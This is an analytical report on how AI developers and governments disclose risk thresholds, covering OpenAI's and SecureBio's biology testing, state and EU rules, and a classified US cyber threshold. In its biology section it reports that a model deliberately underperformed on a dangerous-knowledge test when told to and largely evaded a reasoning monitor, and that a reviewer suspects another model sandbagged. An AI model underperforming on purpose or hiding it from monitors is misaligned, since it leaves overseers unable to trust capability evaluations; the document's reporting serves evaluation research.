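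### Biology scores that depend on refusals

OpenAI has also become more open about what its biology scores mean. It treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the level on each test that the company regards as a sign of High capability. These three tests are examples:

| Test | Warning level | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
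| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. In the third test, which has 60 questions, this moves the score from well below the warning level to well above it. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers (63.3%), plus 16 that OpenAI credited because the model refused or gave only a safe, partial reply. A reader who saw only the 63.3% would think that Astra had fallen short of the experts, when it may just have withheld answers it could have given.

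Astra exceeded three of the four warning levels for High, but OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative. It calls the High classification precautionary and says that more laboratory studies might change it. Astra did not exceed the warning level on any of four tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI had just replaced two tests for that level with three new ones, and it published results from the old tests one last time, which helps readers see whether the change affected the conclusion.

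*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a more sensitive kind of test, which the company ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get non-public information about existing and new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, like those an attacker with no specialised knowledge might use to look for ideas. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details beyond the testing group.

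OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights. It published only the experts' overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Esvelt similarly feared that a search for dangerous ideas might produce some.

The verdict is close to an inability claim, for which some of the Forum's experts wanted more transparency than usual. OpenAI provided less than usual, and nobody outside the testing group could check the details. The secrecy is understandable, because even a generally weak model may have produced one dangerous idea in a hundred. But without telling an attacker which idea to pursue, OpenAI could have revealed how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they made, what they would have counted as success and whether an earlier model had done better or worse.

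### SecureBio's outside assessment

SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found a problem that OpenAI then fixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- **26 October:** SecureBio receives access to the model.
- **30 October:** It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** OpenAI supplies updated versions.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivers its final report.
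- **17 November:** OpenAI releases the model.
- **2 December:** SecureBio publishes its findings.

One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get DNA orders past suppliers' screening. OpenAI protects its models partly by training them to refuse such requests and using separate filters to block them. An early version that SecureBio tested with the biology filters switched off refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Versions with the full safeguards refused every request throughout.

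SecureBio roughly followed the practice security researchers use for software flaws, telling OpenAI first and the public 33 days later, once OpenAI had fixed the problem. By then, publication no longer helped attackers, and it showed that the model's own training had failed as a second line of defence. OpenAI might have mentioned this failure without SecureBio, but it would have had less reason to.

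SecureBio had considerable independence under this arrangement. It chose its own methods and received a version of the model with no biological safeguards, so refusals could not hide that version's capabilities. But it had only four days before its preliminary report, and OpenAI had only four days between the final report and the release. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to disclose such periods because a short one may leave too little time to act on bad news. In this case, OpenAI had enough time after the preliminary report to fix the most serious problem.

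SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on its virology test, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and nearly three times the experts' score of 21.6%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores. OpenAI counts them as wrong, which gives GPT-6 Astra 55.8%, or as correct for its upper estimate, which gives 63.1%. Leaving them out would have given about 60%. All three methods are reasonable, so scores are hard to compare unless reports explain how they counted refusals.

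Other testers disagreed about how much the model had improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, reports that OpenAI's own tests for High capability in biology showed a slight decline, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Sequitur Research, which had the model carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work, found large improvements. OpenAI admits that it does not yet have a warning level for Sequitur's test, so even a large improvement could not show that the model was close to a threshold. The company is nevertheless starting to prepare for models that reach the Critical level in biology by analysing four representative scenarios in more detail.

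OpenAI published these disagreements, which allowed readers to question its conclusion. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed on them. OpenAI did find more signs that this model recognised tests than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. But the test results could also differ for a simpler reason, such as real improvement in some skills but not others.

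The suspicion is hard to dismiss because GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform without being caught when told to. OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably. These results weaken any claim of inability that relies on low scores, however much detail the company publishes about the test, though they don't show that the model underperforms without being told to.

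### Redactions by Anthropic and the US government

One missing number can change how a reader understands a whole report. METR reportedly used the full text of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, just below the company's threshold of 2. Readers of the public version could not have told whether the acceleration was 1.97 or 1.2, which would have been much further from the threshold.

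McCandlish's worry about helping rivals may justify withholding the data behind the estimate, but rivals would learn little from a statement that the factor was between 1.9 and 2. METR could check the figures on the public's behalf, but Anthropic controlled how much METR could reveal. An outside check is more useful to the public if the company and the reviewer agree in advance on a minimum that the reviewer may always publish, such as how close the model is to the threshold.

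The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also limited what it disclosed in a November 2026 report on AI. It withheld the test prompts and did not link its findings to particular products. This kept attackers from using the report to choose the most helpful product or copy a prompt that had worked. But other researchers could not repeat the tests exactly, and customers could not tell whether the findings applied to the product they used. Only people with access to the underlying records could match a finding to a company, so no company had to answer for its results in public.

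The auditors' approach of removing every product's name suits a report to Congress about an industry-wide problem better than a report meant to hold one developer to its promises. It also reduces the signalling problem, because readers can't infer anything about a product from the absence of its name.

In December 2026, US agencies stated that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it, but did not name the methods affected. The agencies warned organisations that they might have to replace some of their encryption. Attackers could also learn from the statement that a search with AI could succeed, though not where to look. Outsiders could not check how serious the weaknesses were or whether their own systems were at risk.

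The agencies had a stronger case for withholding names than most people who find a software flaw. An organisation can take years to replace a cryptographic method built into thousands of devices, and replacing it would not protect encrypted data that attackers may already have copied but can't yet read. But an organisation can't start replacing a weak method until it knows which one is weak, so the agencies would at least have to tell the makers of the affected products privately.

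## Thresholds that laws require to be published and thresholds kept classified

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to reveal about their thresholds, but governments have begun to make some of those decisions. California, New York and the European Union expect large developers to publish an account of their thresholds. The US federal government has created a cyber threshold but has published neither the threshold nor the rules for applying it.

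### The promises made in Seoul

The voluntary commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 go further in one respect than the American laws that followed. Besides defining thresholds for intolerable risk, each company promised to check how close its models were to them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. It also promised to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk.

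A company that fully explained how it chose a threshold would be giving at least a partial derivation, but few have done so. The commitments let a company withhold anything it judges would increase risk, so it is hard to show that a company has broken them. A company may also define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. The threshold doesn't have to be a number, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

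### California's SB 53

California made part of this promise a legal requirement in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

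That wording is loose enough that a company could arguably comply by describing in general terms how it chooses its thresholds. It doesn't have to show that its method produced the right ones. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, these reports include whether the model reached any of the developer's risk thresholds.

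The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
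- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who directs a model step by step through a ransomware attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the attack does. Yet Anterola and colleagues borrowed the $1 billion figure for a calculation that largely covers such crimes.

The definition also sets a baseline for uplift. Information from a model does not count if people can find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the law regulates), so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's model gives the same advice.

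The law sets a number for harm but not for probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a 1 in 10 chance of an incident or a 1 in 10,000 chance. The law also allows a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, as long as the company explains how it will deal with the risk and then does what it said.

California lets developers redact what they publish. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security as permitted reasons, and public safety is another. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full text for five years. A company could therefore withhold a ranking of biological pathways, but it would have to tell readers that something was missing and keep the ranking for a later investigation.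 No official has to approve a redaction in advance, and the main weakness is that the exception for trade secrets covers much more than dangerous information.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original rule was stricter. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Like "severe", "unreasonable" sets no numerical limit, but the ban would have applied whatever a company had written in its own framework.

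The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces that text with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the state adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* finds the same computing threshold as in California and a similar focus on catastrophic risk. The law cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

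### The European code of practice

In the European Union, officials get much more information about thresholds than the public does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk.

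Developers that sign this chapter agree to define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Developers must also justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

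The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework and a detailed report on each model. The public gets summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove anything from the summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary reporting tiers, except that the AI Office can act on the private version.

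| Instrument | What the public sees | What officials also see | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds and how the company chose them, with exceptions | More detail, as appropriate | None |
| SB 53 | A framework and summaries of test results, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
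| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports | The same scale of harm |
| EU code | Summaries, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports | None for harm, but tiers must be measurable |

None of the four requires a developer to quantify the expected harm it will accept or to calculate a capability threshold from that figure. The EU code comes closest. For example, a tier that a model reaches by completing three of ten simulated network attacks would be measurable, and an official could check whether the model had reached it. But the developer would not have to show that expected harm becomes unacceptable at three successes rather than at one or six.

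### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it has no threshold for biology.

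In this wording, "classified" describes the benchmarking process. The threshold that process produces could equally be read as classified too or as a separate product that officials are free to publish. The order also lets officials share "such assessments" with developers and researchers as appropriate.

Many accounts are less careful and describe the threshold itself as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that both the process and the threshold are classified, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, refers to "a classified threshold". Lawyers for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued for related records, have described the order in two ways. Their *Complaint* (2026) refers to "classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds", but their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s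 Motion* (2026), from the same day, argues that the order classifies only the method of benchmarking. The threshold is certainly unpublished, but the order doesn't clearly require it to be classified, so if it is, officials chose to classify it.

For the rest of the system, the order calls for a voluntary framework, which it does not classify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

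### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the finished version with a group of companies on 4 August.

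Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents, citing people briefed at those meetings. The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. It limits which government employees can use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of their access.

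If that account is accurate, the definition has two serious faults as a danger threshold. "State of the art" changes whenever a better model comes out, so a model could stop being covered without becoming any less dangerous. The framework also excludes open models, even though nobody can recall their weights after release.

The official's remark explains why the White House felt free to withhold the framework, but not what harm publishing it would do. The government has good reasons to hide the tests, because developers could train models to fail them and the NSA's choice of tasks might reveal what it knows about attacking computer systems. These reasons apply much less to rules about how long a review may last or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Semafor's columnist suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.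 That is a reason both to doubt that the secret is sinister and to let outside experts improve the process.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

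On 9 September the same group and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent the president a letter signed by 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the progressive Center for American Progress. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but argue that it must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place.

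### The lawsuit and the thirty records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal documents, subject to exemptions. It had received nothing by 1 September, when it sued. It wanted the text of the framework, the terms and names of the participants, the criteria for access, and the legal authority for the system. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse where companies share information about software flaws. It told the court that it was not asking for classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds, so even a complete victory would leave the cyber threshold secret.

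Protect Democracy's main argument in the complaint was about accountability. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, a court cannot review an action it cannot identify, and a company left out of the framework cannot find out why. It also argued that the records were needed quickly, because each new model might go through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month.

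The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, responding for all four agencies, withheld every record it had found and said it could not separate out any part for release.

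| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

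The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but the official's defence in August treated the framework as unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later, which its rules allow in some circumstances. The exemption for internal deliberations is also hard to apply to a finished framework that officials had already presented to companies. It might apply more strongly to the draft order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the programme.

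Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November, and none seems to have been reported by early December. A judge could read the seven pages in private and order the agencies to release the parts that are not sensitive.

### Complying with a threshold you cannot see

A developer can comply with a secret threshold if its only duty is to hand over the model and wait for an answer, just as a traveller can go through an airport scanner without knowing how it works. But the developer can't plan, because it doesn't know before an expensive training run whether the finished model will face a 30-day review. Investors and customers would like to know this too. In August, Axios reported that companies were seeking this kind of clarity early.

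The review's voluntary status is also less reassuring because companies may hesitate to refuse a government that has other powers over them. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. The directive was separate from the new framework and relied on export controls, which the department had never used that way. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

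Courts can examine secret evidence, as judges sometimes do in FOIA cases, and can review decisions that officials justify by national security. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was illegal, as FedScoop reported in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That designation was public and had obvious consequences for a company that could sue. A developer whose model the NSA quietly designates as covered might have trouble identifying a legal injury, because the framework is voluntary and the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

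Suppose a developer did get its case before a judge and argued that its model scored 58 on a test with a threshold of 60. The judge could check the arithmetic if the government produced the test and the threshold in private. But without knowing the criteria, the developer could not explain why the test was unsuitable or why the test's simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, and the developer could do little to help the judge find a mistake.

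### Binding a company to its own threshold

The laws in California and New York have the opposite weakness, since everyone can read the thresholds but companies write them. A company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient. In California, it must publish the new framework and justify any material change within 30 days, which lets critics examine its reasons. But the wording appears to let a company raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons nearly a month later.

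The penalties are small for these companies. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and far less for the leading companies. A developer could gain more than that by releasing a model a few days earlier, so the law probably relies more on embarrassment than on the fine to secure compliance.

Unclear wording can also make a promise hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied the violation. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods. A regulator would have to decide whether to hold the company to what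 readers had understood or to what it said it had meant, a dispute that a more exact threshold would have narrowed.

Companies can also keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their voluntary ones. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements and also has the *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. A company can then change an ambitious voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document it must obey. The law may even encourage companies to keep the binding document as modest as possible.

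A published framework still prevents a company from quietly ignoring its own rule, and SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company can choose a bad rule unless someone else has the power to reject the threshold. The AI Office has some of this power because the EU code requires tiers to be appropriate as well as measurable, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that could be $600 million. Signing the code is optional, though, and Meta, which refused, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

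### Secret tests with published criteria

The AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that officials publish the criteria for a covered model but keep the tests classified. American export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that triggered its rules, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret.

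For a cyber threshold, the government could publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the score that triggers a review. It would keep the software flaws, network layouts and answers to itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is covered if it completes at least five of 50 simulated attacks on secret networks. A developer could build its own networks of similar difficulty and estimate its model's success rate before submitting it:

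| Model's true success rate | Chance of completing at least 5 of 50 attacks |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 8% | 37% |

A developer whose model succeeds 2% of the time could plan on not being covered, while one whose model succeeds 8% of the time would know to allow a month for the review. Developers would not need to see the test questions, but they would depend on the government to describe the difficulty of its networks accurately.

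Companies have an incentive to aim just below published criteria. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China and published the technical limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip whose connection to other chips was slow enough to fall under one of those limits. The government tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia had followed the law as written, and everyone could see which limit needed to change, though critics could still call this a failure of publication. A secret limit would have made the A800 harder to design, but it would also have left exporters guessing which sales were legal.

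Secret tests make the same trick harder for an AI developer. De Mooy would add other checks to the published threshold, such as testing for abilities that appear after training and considering how widely a company will release the model. She regards any single figure as an administrative screen that officials use to choose which models to examine, not as a definition of danger.

De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, after which a developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. A developer whose model is restricted would receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to another authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The notice could help attackers identify a model worth stealing, but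 that danger is smaller for a model the government has just kept off the market than for one that anyone can already use.

Somebody outside the NSA still has to check that the secret tests match the published criteria. Auditors with security clearances could rerun a sample of the tests, confirm that the networks are as difficult as the government claims, and report whether officials applied the same rule to every company. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), also involves external auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies that signed it agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. Those auditors will work for the companies, and checking the government's threshold would require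 a separate mandate.

Legislators could oversee the tests too, as congressional intelligence committees oversee spying. That system's record shows why the criteria themselves should be public. From 2006, a secret court accepted an interpretation of the Patriot Act that let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew this and warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but they were not allowed to explain how. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

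Senators who discovered that the NSA was misapplying a secret AI threshold would be in the same position. If the criteria were public, the senators could at least announce that officials were not following them, without revealing any test. De Mooy also suggests a safeguard in case officials ignore their overseers. If officials repeatedly failed to report on their reviews, the programme would expire unless Congress voted to renew it.
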